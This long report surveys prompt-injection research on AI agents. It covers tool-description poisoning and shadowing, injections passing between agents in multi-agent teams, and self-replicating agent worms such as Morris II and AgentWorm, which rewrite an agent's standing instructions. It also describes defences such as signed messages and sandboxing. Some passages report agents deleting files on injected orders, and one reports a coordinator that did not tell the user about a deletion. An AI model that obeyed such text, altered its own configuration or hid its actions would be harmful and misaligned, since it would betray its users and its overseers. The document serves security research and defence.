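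In tool-description poisoning, an attacker hides instructions in a tool's description, which the model reads but the user usually doesn't see. The security company Invariant Labs disclosed this attack in April 2025, according to *MCPXKIT* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025). *MCPGuard* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that appeared to deliver a daily piece of trivia but made the agent send the user's WhatsApp history to an attacker's phone number.

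A description can also change how the agent uses a different tool, which researchers call shadowing. Suppose the building firm connects a free weather server to help plan roofing work. The server's operator adds a false rule to the weather tool's description about how the assistant should address outgoing mail. Even if the manager never asks about the weather, the assistant has the rule in its context whenever it writes an email. Inspecting the mail tool would reveal nothing, because it is unchanged. Guo and colleagues describe a variant in which an attacker imitates a legitimate tool and claims the original is out of date, so that the agent picks the imitation. In a "rug pull", the operator runs an honest server until people rely on it and then changes the description.

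Shadowing makes a single agent's attack surface grow as links make a network's grow, because each tool's description could affect how the agent uses every other tool. Some of these pairs are more useful to an attacker than others. In *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026), poisoning four of the most important and most frequently used tools in AgentDojo significantly increased attack success against GPT-4o-mini.

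How much the second channel adds depends heavily on the model. Sakib and colleagues found ranking reversals in 44.9% of model pairs, ranging from 38.5% in the travel setting to 57.7% in the office setting. Averaged over all models and settings, the attacker's text succeeded 37.5% of the time in outputs and 31.5% in descriptions. An attacker who always knew the better channel for each model and setting would have succeeded 46.5% of the time. Adding descriptions as a second channel therefore raised the success rate by 9 percentage points on average, far less than the 31.5% that descriptions achieved alone, because many models were vulnerable in both channels or mainly in outputs.

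Gemini 3 Flash, whose large gap appeared earlier, and GPT-5.4 account for most of those 9 points. None of the 403 attacks through tool outputs succeeded against GPT-5.4, but between 18% and 41% of those through tool descriptions did, depending on the setting. These were the only two models against which attacks through outputs succeeded less than 10% of the time, so a firm that tested only outputs and chose the two models that looked safest would have picked them.

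Defences can also miss attacks through tool descriptions. On the banking tasks, Sakib and colleagues tried a defence that repeats the user's request to the model. It cut the success rate of attacks through tool outputs from 18.1% to 10.4%, but attacks through descriptions still succeeded more than half the time. A filter that withholds tools from the agent stopped every attack in both channels, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 64.6% to 27.1%. These figures come from three models and one main style of injection, and other attacks might work better through different channels.

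### Sources the agent never reads

A source doesn't add to an agent's exposure in a task where the agent never reads it. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) tested how much an injection's position matters. He wrote 20 scenarios, each with a request that an agent could fulfil by calling three tools in order. He placed the injection in the output of the first tool, the second, and so on up to a fifth position. An attack counted as successful if the agent made a later tool call containing the attacker's chosen target, such as an email address.

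With GPT-4o-mini, the attack worked in 12 of the 20 scenarios at the first position, 4 at the second and 2 at the third. After a statistical adjustment for small counts, the odds of success fell about threefold with each later position. No attack succeeded at the fourth or fifth position, but all tasks needed only three tools, so the work would normally have ended by then.

The agent often finished before it reached the injection. For instance, it answered a question about the week's meetings after opening the calendar and never called the contact tool that held the planted text. It finished early in 13 of the 20 runs at each of the second and third positions. In the runs where it read the injection, it obeyed 12 times out of 18 at the first position, 4 out of 7 at the second and 2 out of 7 at the third. The agent may have become somewhat harder to divert as it went on, but 7 runs at each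 later position are too few to show it.

Claude Haiku 4.5 did not obey the injection at any position, partly because it used fewer tools. With the injection in the first position, it called no tools in 9 of the 20 scenarios and resisted in the other 11. Allowing GPT-4o-mini three, five or seven turns made almost no difference, because it usually stopped once it had an answer.

This small study, which used short tasks and an old model, suggests that the number of connected sources overstates an agent's exposure and that the number it reads per task is a better measure. That number probably rises as people give agents longer jobs. An agent that works for a day on a software project will read far more than three tool outputs, and it can't finish early by answering from the first one.

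### Experiments that add tools and servers

Only a few experiments have changed the number of tools or servers while trying to keep everything else the same, and they used older or small models. In the most direct one, *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) connected agents to one, two, three or five MCP servers, one of which the attacker controlled. The agents ran on three models from 2024. Attacks succeeded 47.8% of the time with one server, 58.4% with two, 67.1% with three and 78.3% with five.

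The extra servers were honest, so they gave the attacker no new place to plant text. They gave the hijacked agent more tools to misuse and more data to reach. The results closely fit a simple rule in which each extra server turns a fifth of the remaining failures into successes:

$$P(n) = 1 - 0.522 \times 0.8^{\,n-1}$$

This gives 58.2%, 66.6% and 78.6% for two, three and five servers, a curve with the same shape as the one for independent exposures. Three points are weak evidence for a law, however, and Maloyan and Namiot don't report the number of trials or a margin of error. The kind of attack may also have changed with the number of servers. Their 47.8% for one server is the same as their figure for ordinary injections in content, while attacks that cross between servers need at least two.

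More tools can also make an attack harder. *SEAL* (2026) prepared an attack on a small model with three tools, then added more tools. The attack still worked moderately well with four or five tools but failed completely with twenty. When the researchers prepared it for larger tool sets, it succeeded 66.7% of the time with twenty. A large tool set therefore seems to protect an agent only from attackers who don't know roughly which tools it has.

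Competition between sources has a similar effect when an agent finds its material by searching. *EVOMAL* (2026) planted malicious skills, which are reusable tools, in a collection that a coding agent searches for the best matches to its task. With one planted skill among 232 harmless ones, the attack's success rate was 19.6%. It rose to 41.8% with eight planted skills, but only to 43.1% with sixteen. If each skill had an independent 19.6% chance of success, eight would have reached 83%. Removing harmless skills raised the rate to 60.1%, because the planted ones then competed with fewer others for the few places in the search results. The number of poisoned items may therefore matter less when an agent retrieves items by searching than when the program puts every item into the context, as it does with tool descriptions.

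A developer can also have a separate model, called a router, choose the tools before the agent sees them. Rai tested this in a simulated workplace with 42 tools, where the router passed the agent an average of 2.6 tools per task. The agent reads fewer tool descriptions, but the router has to read the descriptions to choose. Rai found that a poisoned description could completely steer a router built from an ordinary prompted language model, so a router may just move part of the exposure from the agent to itself.

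The shorter list did little harm to ordinary work. One of Rai's three agents completed 82% of tasks with the router and 86% without it, another completed 87% either way, and the weakest improved from 36% to 56% with the router. In *MCP-Universe* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4's success on navigation tasks fell from 22% to 11% when it was connected to seven servers with 94 tools, most of them irrelevant to the task. Disconnecting rarely used tools may therefore improve an agent's performance as well as its security.

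It is less clear whether an attacker gains by combining several channels in one attack. In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025), mixed attacks succeeded more often than the single attacks they combined. Hao and Tan (2026), in *MCP Pitfall Lab*, found no consistent advantage in 2,579 runs with four models. They suggest that an attack with more steps can fail at more points. Either way, extra channels give an attacker more options.

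### Antigravity

Google's Antigravity is a coding environment whose agent can read the web, work with the user's files and operate a browser. The security company PromptArmor demonstrated an attack that used all three, as Willison reports in *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*. The researchers made a web page that looked like a software integration guide and hid instructions in it in text one pixel high. When the agent read the guide, Google's Gemini model collected credentials and code from the user's workspace.

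Gemini then used a second agent, Antigravity's browser subagent, to open a malicious site and deliver the stolen data. The subagent visits web pages on behalf of the main agent. A programmer would ordinarily want the web reader to look up documentation, the file access to write code, and the browser to test the result.

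## How far does an injection travel between agents in one application?

In the Antigravity attack, a single hop to the browser subagent was enough to get the data out. Many applications use larger teams, in which a developer gives each agent one part of a task and fixes in advance which agents report to which. A research application might have one agent that searches the web, several that plan, check and write, and one that saves files. Only the search agent reads text from strangers, and the agent with the most dangerous tools may be several hops away.

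Researchers have measured the spread of injections between agents less often than attacks on single agents. *ACIArena* (2026) presents the first benchmark specifically for injections that pass between agents, while AgentDojo and similar tests mainly cover agents working alone.

### What can happen at a hop

Suppose an attacker posing as a supplier sends the building firm an email with an instruction to change the supplier's bank details. The mail assistant then writes a note about the morning's mail for the bookkeeping agent. If it pastes the email into the note, the bookkeeping agent reads the attacker's own words. If it paraphrases the email, it might ask the bookkeeping agent to enter the new details. If it summarises the email as "one message from a supplier", the bookkeeping agent never receives the instruction. The bookkeeping agent may also receive the instruction in full and ignore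 it.

When an agent paraphrases an injected instruction before passing it on, it can remove the attacker's carefully tuned wording. Paraphrasing can also help the attacker, because the request now comes from another agent in the application and nothing in it shows that an outsider wrote the original.

Agents seem to ignore injections more often than they refuse them. *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) reports this for single agents, after checking that the agent had retrieved the planted text. A refusal would warn the developer, but an injection that one agent ignores may stay in a message or file until another agent reads it.

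An injection travels further than one hop only if it makes each agent write the instruction out again. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured reading and writing separately, in simulations where people's personal assistants exchanged files. Assistants that read an infected file adopted the planted goal in 69 to 100% of cases, depending on the model. Infected assistants reproduced the goal in 69% of the files they wrote, and about half as often when they ran on GPT-5.6 Luna or Kimi-K2.6, the two more resistant models. Assistants also tended to keep the goal but reword the instruction that told them to pass it on. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 98% of assistants adopted the goal, but only 71% also kept enough of that instruction to spread it.

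### Multiplying the hops

If an injection has the same independent chance $q$ of getting through each hop, as in the earlier route counts, its chance of getting through $h$ hops is $q^h$. For six hops, that is 53% at $q = 0.9$, 12% at $q = 0.7$, and less than 2% at $q = 0.5$. The chance halves every $\ln 0.5 / \ln q$ hops, which is 6.6 hops at $q = 0.9$ and 1.9 at $q = 0.7$. If the agents differ, the overall chance is the product of their separate chances, so one very resistant agent protects every agent after it in the line.

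*Share-Borne AI Virus* fits its simulations with a version of this model in which the first hop has its own chance of success and all later hops share another. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the attack reached a first assistant in 80% of runs, a second in 57% and a third in 40%, and the fitted chance for each later hop was 0.71. That chance was 0.84 for Kimi-K2.6, 0.93 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.98 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

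The chance $q$ may be constant partly because of how the attack was designed. Infected assistants sent their files through the attacker's server, which put a clean copy of the injection into each file. Without that server, the injected text degraded with every hop, so $q$ would presumably fall along the chain.

The fitted 0.71 also differs from the chance that one file infects one reader, which is only about a quarter for GPT-5.6 Luna. An infected assistant reproduced the goal in roughly a third of its files, and a reader adopted it 69% of the time. The chains continued more than a quarter of the time, presumably because each assistant wrote several files and several people's assistants read them.

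Repeated attempts have the same effect inside an application whose agents talk in rounds. If each agent gets three independent chances to pass an injection on, a 50% chance per hop becomes 87.5%, and the chance of surviving four hops rises from 6% to 59%. The real increase is probably smaller, as with the repeated attacks on Claude Opus 4.5.

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured attacks on chains of agents over several rounds of discussion. Some agents acted as attackers and fed false information to the others. On a set of commonsense questions, the attack succeeded 22 to 29% of the time at the start and 34 to 52% after three more rounds, depending on the model. On mathematics problems, the success rate changed little, and it fell with two of the four models, perhaps because the other agents could check the working. The researchers then trained a detector to find suspect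 agents and cut their outgoing links, which lowered the success rate on the commonsense questions to 23 to 35%.

The simple model also fails when an injection has a second route to the same agent, even if the developer added that route as a safeguard. In a case from *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), a user asked a team of agents to summarise a page about programming practices, and the page contained an instruction to delete a file. The first subagent fetched the page, deleted the file and returned the summary. A second subagent, assigned to verify the first one's work, fetched the same page, confirmed its headings and topics, and carried out the same deletion. The coordinating agent accepted both answers and did not tell the user about the deletion. Both subagents ran on the same model, so the check exposed that model to the same injection a second time.

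### Shared message history

The number of hops also depends on how much of the team's conversation each agent reads. If each agent reads only the previous agent's message, the last of five agents is four hops from the first. If every agent reads the full history, the last agent can read the first agent's message directly, and a resistant agent in the middle no longer protects those after it. With $q = 0.8$, the chance that an injection gets from the first agent to the last is 41% when agents read only the previous message and at least 80% when they read the full history.

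In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) tested both arrangements in an early experiment on such teams. The first agent read an email, a PDF or a web page, and later agents with roles such as strategist, summariser, editor and writer refined the result. The researchers wrote 120 user instructions and paired each with planted texts for three kinds of attack (scams, manipulated content and links to malware), for a total of 360 test cases. They tested data theft separately. All the agents ran on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo, which are now old models.

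The study compared an injection that told each agent to pass on a copy of it with a plain one that only made the first agent give an order to the second. With shared history, copying raised the success rate of the three simpler attacks by about 14% for GPT-4o and roughly tripled it for GPT-3.5. With local history, where agents saw only part of the conversation, the self-copying injection succeeded about 20% less often than with shared history. A relative drop of that size would be consistent with an 80% chance of getting through each hop in a team of three, or 93% in a team of five. The plain injection rarely got past two agents with local history, so reaching a third usually required a self-copying one.

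The data theft attack needed at least three agents: one to read the planted document, one to fetch private records and one to write code that sent them out. None of these agents had the lethal trifecta alone, but the messages between them combined their abilities. The injection carried a kind of shared notepad, where the second agent put the records for the third to send. Dividing the three abilities among several agents therefore doesn't remove the danger if their messages can connect them. Making the injection copy itself didn't always help the attacker. In larger teams with shared history, the plain injection did about 8% better, probably because copying the text gave each agent one more thing to get wrong.

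When self-copying attacks failed, GPT-4o had ignored the injection in 66% of cases, compared with 9% for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 more often copied the text incompletely, did nothing or made an error, and it sometimes applied the user's request to the injection itself. It was still harder to infect overall, partly because it was too unreliable to carry out the attack.

Lee and Tiwari also tried labelling every agent's message with its sender's name, so that the next agent wouldn't mistake it for the user's words. The label alone cut the attack's success by only 5%. Special symbols that marked other agents' text, when used alone, let through 76% of attacks once the researchers had designed an attack against them. Labels and symbols together stopped every attack in the test. The researchers wrote their attacks by hand and warned that automatically generated ones might get past the labels.

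### Five topologies

Liang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Trust Your Upstream*, first tried two existing attacks that succeeded in 37 to 77% of tests on single agents. Neither attack made any of three multi-agent frameworks carry out a harmful action. In LangManus, one of the three, a deceptive pop-up fooled the agent that browsed the web, but the instruction never reached the agent that handled files. Dividing work among agents can therefore stop an attack that wasn't designed to spread between them.

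The researchers then planned an attack route from the agent that read outside material to one that could run commands, and tailored the planted text to the role of each agent along the way. They ran 9,000 trials on Magentic-One, LangManus and OWL, each arranged in five topologies, with teams running on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet or DeepSeek-R1. The attacker's goal was either a harmless diversion, such as running a diagnostic command, or damage, such as deleting files. The table gives averages across the frameworks and models.

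| Topology | Pattern of links | Harmless diversion | Harmful action | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | All agents report to a central one | 67% | 61% | 64% |
| Tree | Instructions pass down a hierarchy | 65% | 57% | 61% |
| Ring | Messages travel both ways round a loop | 61% | 53% | 57% |
| Chain | Each agent passes its work to the next | 59% | 49% | 54% |
| Mesh | Many links with several possible routes | 55% | 48% | 51% |

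The mesh had the most routes but the lowest success rate, further evidence that counting routes overstates the risk. Liang and colleagues suggest that hubs relay instructions with little loss, while the extra messages in a mesh give agents more chances to dilute or filter them. But an injection could reach its target in two hops in the star and needed six in the chain, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of topology. The model mattered slightly more than the topology, with average success rates of 50% for GPT-4o, 57% for DeepSeek-R1 and 66% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

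Much of the resistance came from the first agent, which read the planted text and passed the instruction on in 76% of attempts, averaged over all settings. If that rate was the same in every topology, the six hops of the chain lowered the attack's success rate by only another 22 percentage points, which implies a chance of about 94% per hop. The two hops of the star imply 92% per hop. An attack tailored to every agent on its route therefore became only slightly less likely to succeed with each hop.

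An attack without this knowledge did much worse. When the hijacked agent sent the instruction in all directions, the success rate fell to around 20% for harmless diversions and below 10% for harmful actions in nearly every setting. But in a related test on chains of agents, the text that reached the last agent scored 0.90 out of 1 for similarity in meaning to the original instruction. An agent can evidently receive an instruction almost intact without acting on it, so a developer who traces only where the text goes would overestimate the danger.

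A longer route sometimes worked better for the attacker. In the mesh, the planned route had six hops, although a three-hop route was available. When the researchers used the shorter route, average success fell from 51% to about 25%. They attribute this to influence building up as several agents repeat the same instruction over several rounds. Under the formula $q^h$, the longer route should succeed less often, because each extra agent is another chance for the attack to fail.

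Keeping the topology secret offers little protection if outsiders can use the application. The researchers reconstructed the agents and links by sending queries as an ordinary user would, with an average accuracy score of 0.94 out of 1. A stranger who can only email the building firm couldn't question its agents like this, so his chances of success may be closer to the much lower rates for the undirected attack.

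They also attacked two public applications, which they ran on their own machines: GPT-Researcher, which has eight agents, and TradingAgents, which uses twelve to analyse investments. The attack succeeded in 17 of 20 scenarios, but they allowed up to ten rounds of refinement for each, so this result isn't comparable to the single-attempt rates in the table. Two of the three failed attacks failed because the planted text ended up in an output file that no agent read again. In the third, the application converted the outside material into a table of numbers, which left little room for the attacker's text.

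Their proposed defence checks whether an agent's summary of a page matches what the page visibly shows. If the two differ, it lowers the trust placed in that agent and its neighbours and restricts what they may do. In a preliminary test with GPT-4o, the attack success rate fell from 48.4% to 5.2%, a reduction of 89%. The researchers describe this as blocking 94.8% of attacks, but that figure includes attempts that would have failed anyway.

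Some evidence suggests that distance also matters with newer models. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) wrote a spreading idea into the standing instructions of one agent in a team of six coding agents. The idea spread much less when it had to pass through one intermediate agent, and a short warning in the other agents' instructions almost stopped it.

### Pieces that are harmless alone

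Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, built an attack from a phrase in the user's request and hidden text in the standing instructions of an outside supplier's agent. Each piece was meant to look harmless. A coordinating agent split each request into parts and sent them to specialist agents. The attack worked only if the part with the phrase reached the tampered agent and the hidden text then took effect.

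With GPT-5-mini, the attack succeeded in 73% of runs when the phrase and the hidden text were both present. The phrase alone triggered the behaviour in 5% of runs and the hidden text alone in 3%. With neither present, the behaviour never occurred. Llama 4 Scout gave a similar result, at 69% with both. The difference between using both pieces and only one was less clear with smaller models. The hidden text alone worked in 40% of runs for Gemma-2B and 50% for Mistral-7B in at least one arrangement, so it was unlikely to pass as harmless with those models.

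Filters that inspect one message at a time performed poorly because neither piece looks suspicious alone. Restricting the agents to an approved list of tools reduced the success rate with GPT-5-mini from 73% to 62%, and sending each agent only its own part of the request reduced it to 58%.

This is the strongest case for combinatorial growth, because it affects how much a defender has to test. With 100 possible phrases and 20 agents, testing each phrase and agent separately takes 120 checks, while testing every pairing takes 2,000. The number would grow even faster if an attack could depend on three or more pieces. The attacker doesn't need to search all these combinations, because he designs the pieces to fit each other.

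The experiment can't show how team size affects the success of attacks. It used a formula in place of the software that decides which agent gets each part of a request, and in that formula the chance of reaching the tampered agent doesn't depend on how many other agents there are. Adding an honest agent also adds no new piece of the attack. The attacker in this study already controlled both the user's request and one agent, which is much more than a stranger sending an email controls. The 73% success rate applies when the phrase strongly attracts the request to the tampered agent; without that pull, the rate was 22%. An attack counted as successful if the agent printed an agreed marker, which is a weaker test than theft or damage.

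### Defending a team of six

Paul and Nandy grouped their 14 ways of attacking a team of financial analysis agents by where the injected text entered. The average success rate within each group was 19% for the user's input, 43% for tool outputs, 31% for messages between agents and 28% for the coordinator's decisions. The overall rate was 31.2%.

The 31% for messages appears to be a rate per hop, since at least some of these attacks begin with an agent that is already hijacked. If so, and if the steps are independent, an outsider's text would get through a tool output and then one message about 13% of the time ($0.43 \times 0.31$), and would also get through a second message about 4% of the time. Both rates are far lower than those in Liang and colleagues' experiments, where the attacker tailored the text to its route.

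The researchers then added four defences, separately and then together. The first cryptographically signed every message and attached a record of the agents that had contributed to it. The second checked the format and length of all text entering or leaving an agent and used a small classifier to look for instructions. The third limited each agent to the tools its role required and enforced the limit outside the model. The fourth watched for unusual patterns of messages.

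| Defence | User input | Tool outputs | Between agents | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the agents only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Checks on text | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tools limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Monitoring of messages | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Each defence worked mainly against one or two kinds of attack, so a team protected only by signatures would still be fully vulnerable to a poisoned document. Limiting tools also stopped every attempt in the tests to use a tool outside an agent's role, because a hijacked agent had no access to it. The rates above don't capture this effect. The full set of defences added about 0.2 seconds to a workflow that took 4.8 seconds, and the classifier wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless text.

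A signature proves which agent sent a message, but a hijacked agent can presumably sign a harmful message too, so the fall from 31% to 2.8% is surprisingly large. The attached record of contributors may account for some of it. It is also unclear why the checks on text made no difference for messages between agents, even though they covered those too.

Paul and Nandy give the combined success rate as 4.2%, but their figures for the four groups, weighted by the number of attacks in each, average 3.2%. The difference is small compared with the fall from 31.2%, and other features of the study matter more. They reported only the highest rate among the three older models, which makes the team look more vulnerable than it would be with a typical one. They refined the planted texts to get past the agents' instructions but didn't run adaptive attacks against the four defences, so a determined attacker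 might succeed considerably more often than 4.2% of the time. They also used six agents in every test, so the results don't show whether a seventh would have made the team easier or harder to attack.

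## What have demonstrations of self-replicating injections shown?

The experiments on teams of agents stayed inside one application, whose developer had decided which agents would read each other's messages. Email and group chats also connect agents that belong to different people, so an injection that makes each agent copy it into its output could spread from one owner's agent to the next. The attacker would only have to send the first message. Researchers call such a self-replicating injection an agent worm, after the computer worms that spread from machine to machine. An agent worm consists only of text that agents obey, whereas the prototype described in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026) is malware that uses a language model to break into computers.

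### The cycle

Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, divide a worm's progress into five steps:

1. An agent reads the attacker's text in a message, document or web page.
2. It saves the text, or its own version of it, in a persistent carrier, such as a memory file or a stored message.
3. The program later puts the carrier's content back into the agent's context.
4. The agent copies the injection into a message or a shared file.
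5. Another agent reads that output, and the cycle starts again.

At the building firm, the mail assistant might save a planted instruction with its notes on a supplier. A week later, it could read the notes while writing to a subcontractor and add the instruction to its message. If the subcontractor's assistant also keeps notes, the cycle can continue in a company the attacker has never contacted.

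Zha and Wang write the dangerous part as an order of events:

$$W(f) \prec R(f) \prec A$$

Here $W(f)$ is a write that puts the attacker's text into a carrier $f$, $R(f)$ is a later read that returns it to the model's context, and $A$ is a harmful action, including passing the text on. A poisoned note does nothing until an agent with tools reads it. Zha and Wang therefore consider reading more dangerous than writing in these systems, whereas computer security has traditionally treated writing as the main threat to a system's integrity.

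### Morris II

*Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) describes an early worm, Morris II, named after the 1988 internet worm. It used email assistants that perform the second and third steps automatically. These assistants store all incoming mail in a database. When the user writes an email, the assistant retrieves similar messages and gives them to the model as background. If one of them contains the worm, the model copies the worm and private details from the other messages into the draft. The user still chooses the recipient, so the details go to the user's contacts and not to the attacker.

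Cohen and colleagues built such an assistant themselves and filled it with real emails from the energy company Enron, 100 from each of 20 employees. They added the worm to each employee's database and had Gemini 1.5 Flash write 3,000 drafts. When the program retrieved 20 emails per draft, about 20% of replies and expanded drafts contained both private data and an exact copy of the worm. Emails written from a subject line alone contained both less often, because the subject lines were less similar to the worm's text.

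The main obstacle for the worm seems to have been retrieval. A larger context made the program more likely to retrieve the worm, but the effect depended on what the email appeared to be about. When the program retrieved 70% of the database, it included the worm 77.1% of the time with one harmless opening paragraph and 19.5% of the time with another. It would include a randomly chosen email 70% of the time, so even the better opening gave only a small advantage. Retrieval also depended on the software that measures similarity. When the program retrieved 60% of the database, it included the worm 57.1% of the time with one method and 19.9% with another.

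Once in the context, the worm usually survived. In a separate test, Cohen and colleagues assumed that the program always retrieved the worm, and passed it through the 20 employees' assistants in 50 different orders. With 10 to 100 emails in the context, more than 90% of the chains still produced an exact copy and some private data up to the 11th hop. By the 20th hop, only 40% to 80% did, depending on the size of the context. If the chance of success had been the same at every hop, at least 83% would have remained, so copying apparently became less reliable as the chain grew. With ten emails in the context, Claude 3.5 Sonnet still copied the worm almost every time at the 20th hop, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate had fallen to 64%.

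These hops were easier than real ones would be. The researchers counted each draft as delivered without sending it, so no user could notice the block of strange text in it. They also gave every employee the same assistant.

Their proposed guardrail, the Virtual Donkey, looks for similarities between what the model reads and what it writes, since a worm has to appear in both. It detected every worm in their tests and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless cases. If ten emails in 10,000 carried a worm, it would catch all ten and raise about 150 false alarms, which might be too many for a person to check. The guardrail also worked on worms with unfamiliar wording and on a second collection of emails. A worm that spread as a link or in different words would leave less similarity to detect.

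### A worm in an agent's standing instructions

A worm stored only in a mail database has to wait for the program to retrieve it. AgentWorm, first released as ClawWorm, avoids this by getting the agent to edit its own standing instructions, which the program loads at the start of every session. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested it on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. OpenClaw had more than 40,000 active installations in April 2026. Its agents can run commands, edit files and post in chat groups with other people's agents. Some also use Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

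Zhang and colleagues ran several unmodified copies of OpenClaw on one computer and connected them through a private relay instead of real chat services. They infected the first agent themselves and prepared the attacker's web pages and skill packages, which are add-ons from a public marketplace. They also scripted the ordinary messages that prompted agents to reply, but left everything else to the agents.

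An infected agent could spread the injection by sharing a link to the attacker's page, recommending a malicious skill package, or writing the instructions in the chat. The researchers combined each of these routes with three harmful tasks: collecting information about the computer, wasting its resources, and fetching further orders from the attacker. They ran each of the nine combinations 50 times on each of five models, for 2,250 trials in total. An attack succeeded if the agent stored the injection, ran the harmful task after a restart, and passed the injection on when it received an ordinary message in a new channel.

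The overall success rate was 63%, with large differences between models and routes:

| Model | Web page | Skill package | Chat message | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| All models | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

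Skill packages were the most successful route. GLM-5 resisted most web pages and chat messages, but nine out of ten packages succeeded against it. A model's resistance to strangers in a chat is therefore a poor guide to how it handles an add-on. Sakib and colleagues found much the same for tool outputs and descriptions. The 82% figure may overstate the danger, because the researchers list pre-installed packages among the scripted parts of the test. It may not fully reflect whether an agent would agree to install one.

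In tests by Zhang and colleagues, an injection that reached GLM-5 through the chat succeeded in 62% of trials when the harmful task was to collect information, but in only 16% when the agent had to fetch further orders. These results contradict their conclusion that success depends entirely on the route and not on the task.

### Retries, silent spread and longer chains

An infected agent could try each target up to three times. Retries raised the average success rate from 46% on the first attempt to 63%. The rate rose from 54% to 78% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 22% to 40% for Kimi-K2.5, but only from 48% to 56% for GLM-5.

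Zhang and colleagues suggest that repeated contact weakens a model's safeguards. But if the attempts were independent, three of them would have succeeded 90% of the time against DeepSeek-V3.2, 53% against Kimi-K2.5 and 86% against GLM-5. The actual gains were smaller, as with the repeated attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, so the retries may simply have helped in the easier cases.

AgentWorm stores two separate instructions, one to run the harmful task when a session starts and one to pass the injection on during ordinary conversation. An agent can therefore spread the worm without doing any other damage. Kimi-K2.5 passed the injection on in 55% of trials but completed all three stages of the attack in only 40%, so in about 15% it spread the worm without running the harmful task. Zhang and colleagues call such agents asymptomatic carriers, and their owners would have little reason to look for an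 infection.

No agent removed the injection by itself. In 90 further trials, the researchers restarted each infected agent five times, and the stored text was still there at the end of every trial. The agents repeated the harmful task after 78 to 90% of the restarts, depending on the route.

The main trials checked whether an infected agent sent the injection out, without waiting for a further agent to catch it. Zhang and colleagues tested this separately with 30 chains per route, each up to five hops long:

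| Route | Average chain length | Chance of success per hop | Chance of five hops at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill package | 4.8 | 96% | 82% |
| Web page | 4.1 | 86% | 47% |
| Chat message | 3.0 | 74% | 22% |

The last column is $q^5$, where $q$ is the chance per hop. At a constant 74%, a chain would average 2.2 hops out of five, not 3.0. The reported lengths fit better if they include the first agent, which the researchers infected themselves, so the worm may have travelled about one hop less than reported.

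The worm spreads further through skill packages and web pages than through chat. The agent passes on only a recommendation or a link, and the next agent fetches a fresh copy from the marketplace or the attacker's site. In chat, the model has to reproduce the whole injection, and the wording weakens with each hop until an order reads more like a suggestion. This limits a worm that depends on agents to copy it, but gives no protection when the attacker can host the original, although somebody could take down the hosted page or package.

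Zhang and colleagues expect AgentWorm to spread more slowly outside their testbed, because in real chat groups other messages compete for an agent's attention, people may notice the odd requests, and some owners change the default settings. They also projected their success rates onto a population of 40,000 agents, using further assumptions about how often agents meet and how quickly owners clean up infected agents.

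### Where the cycle can be broken

The simplest defence is a written warning in the agent's standing instructions. Zhang and colleagues tested warnings from the OpenClaw community on four of the five models, which the worm infected 65% of the time without any warning. General advice to be careful lowered the rate to 55%, telling the agent to treat outside content as data lowered it to 53%, and explicitly forbidding it to change its own configuration lowered it to 37%. The difference between 55% and 53% is too small to show that the second warning worked better than the first. The strictest warning helped, but once the worm has been saved, it is in the same file as the warning and has equal authority. The agent often followed the worm's instructions because they were more concrete.

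OpenClaw also has controls that work outside the model, including one that limits the commands an agent can run. This control stopped the harmful task every time. The overall success rate fell to zero because an attack had to complete all three stages to count, but that rate alone doesn't show whether the worm can still spread. With the control on, agents still stored the injection in 75% of trials and passed it on in 70%, compared with 79% and 76% without it. The worm could still spread because agents didn't need to run a command to edit a file or send a message.

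Sandboxing did stop the injection. With this setting, OpenClaw runs all tools in a temporary environment and discards their file changes when the session ends. The injection never reached the real standing instructions, so it was gone by the next session and the agent had nothing to pass on. The agent presumably also loses legitimate changes to those instructions.

Few OpenClaw users seem to enable the sandbox or limit which commands the agent can run. In April 2026, Zhang and colleagues collected OpenClaw configuration files that people had published on GitHub and could read 82 of them. None enabled the sandbox, three limited commands, and 51 required authentication. Authentication controls who may connect to the agent, but the worm arrives in a message that the agent is already allowed to read. People who publish their settings may not be typical, and even in a random sample, finding none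 in 82 would be consistent with up to about 4% of users enabling the sandbox. Users probably leave such controls off partly because they are inconvenient. One owner reported spending 20 to 30 minutes a day approving the agent's commands and downgraded to avoid it.

Zha and Wang ran a similar test by removing permissions from one of their agents. When infected, the agent kept the injection but couldn't spread it if it lacked permission to send messages, and could spread it but not keep it if it lacked permission to write files. Removing both permissions prevented the agent from keeping or spreading the injection, but left it too restricted for normal work. These results suggest that sandboxing may have worked so well because AgentWorm relies on a stored file, and that a worm copied within a single session might still spread.

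### From one framework to another

Differences between agent frameworks could limit a worm, as differences between operating systems limit ordinary malware. Zhang and colleagues tested AgentWorm on Hermes Agent, which Nous Research developed independently of OpenClaw. Hermes Agent's scanner blocked the original harmful tasks every time. After the researchers adapted the attack, it succeeded in 57% of 60 trials with Minimax-M2.5, compared with 91% for skill packages on OpenClaw.

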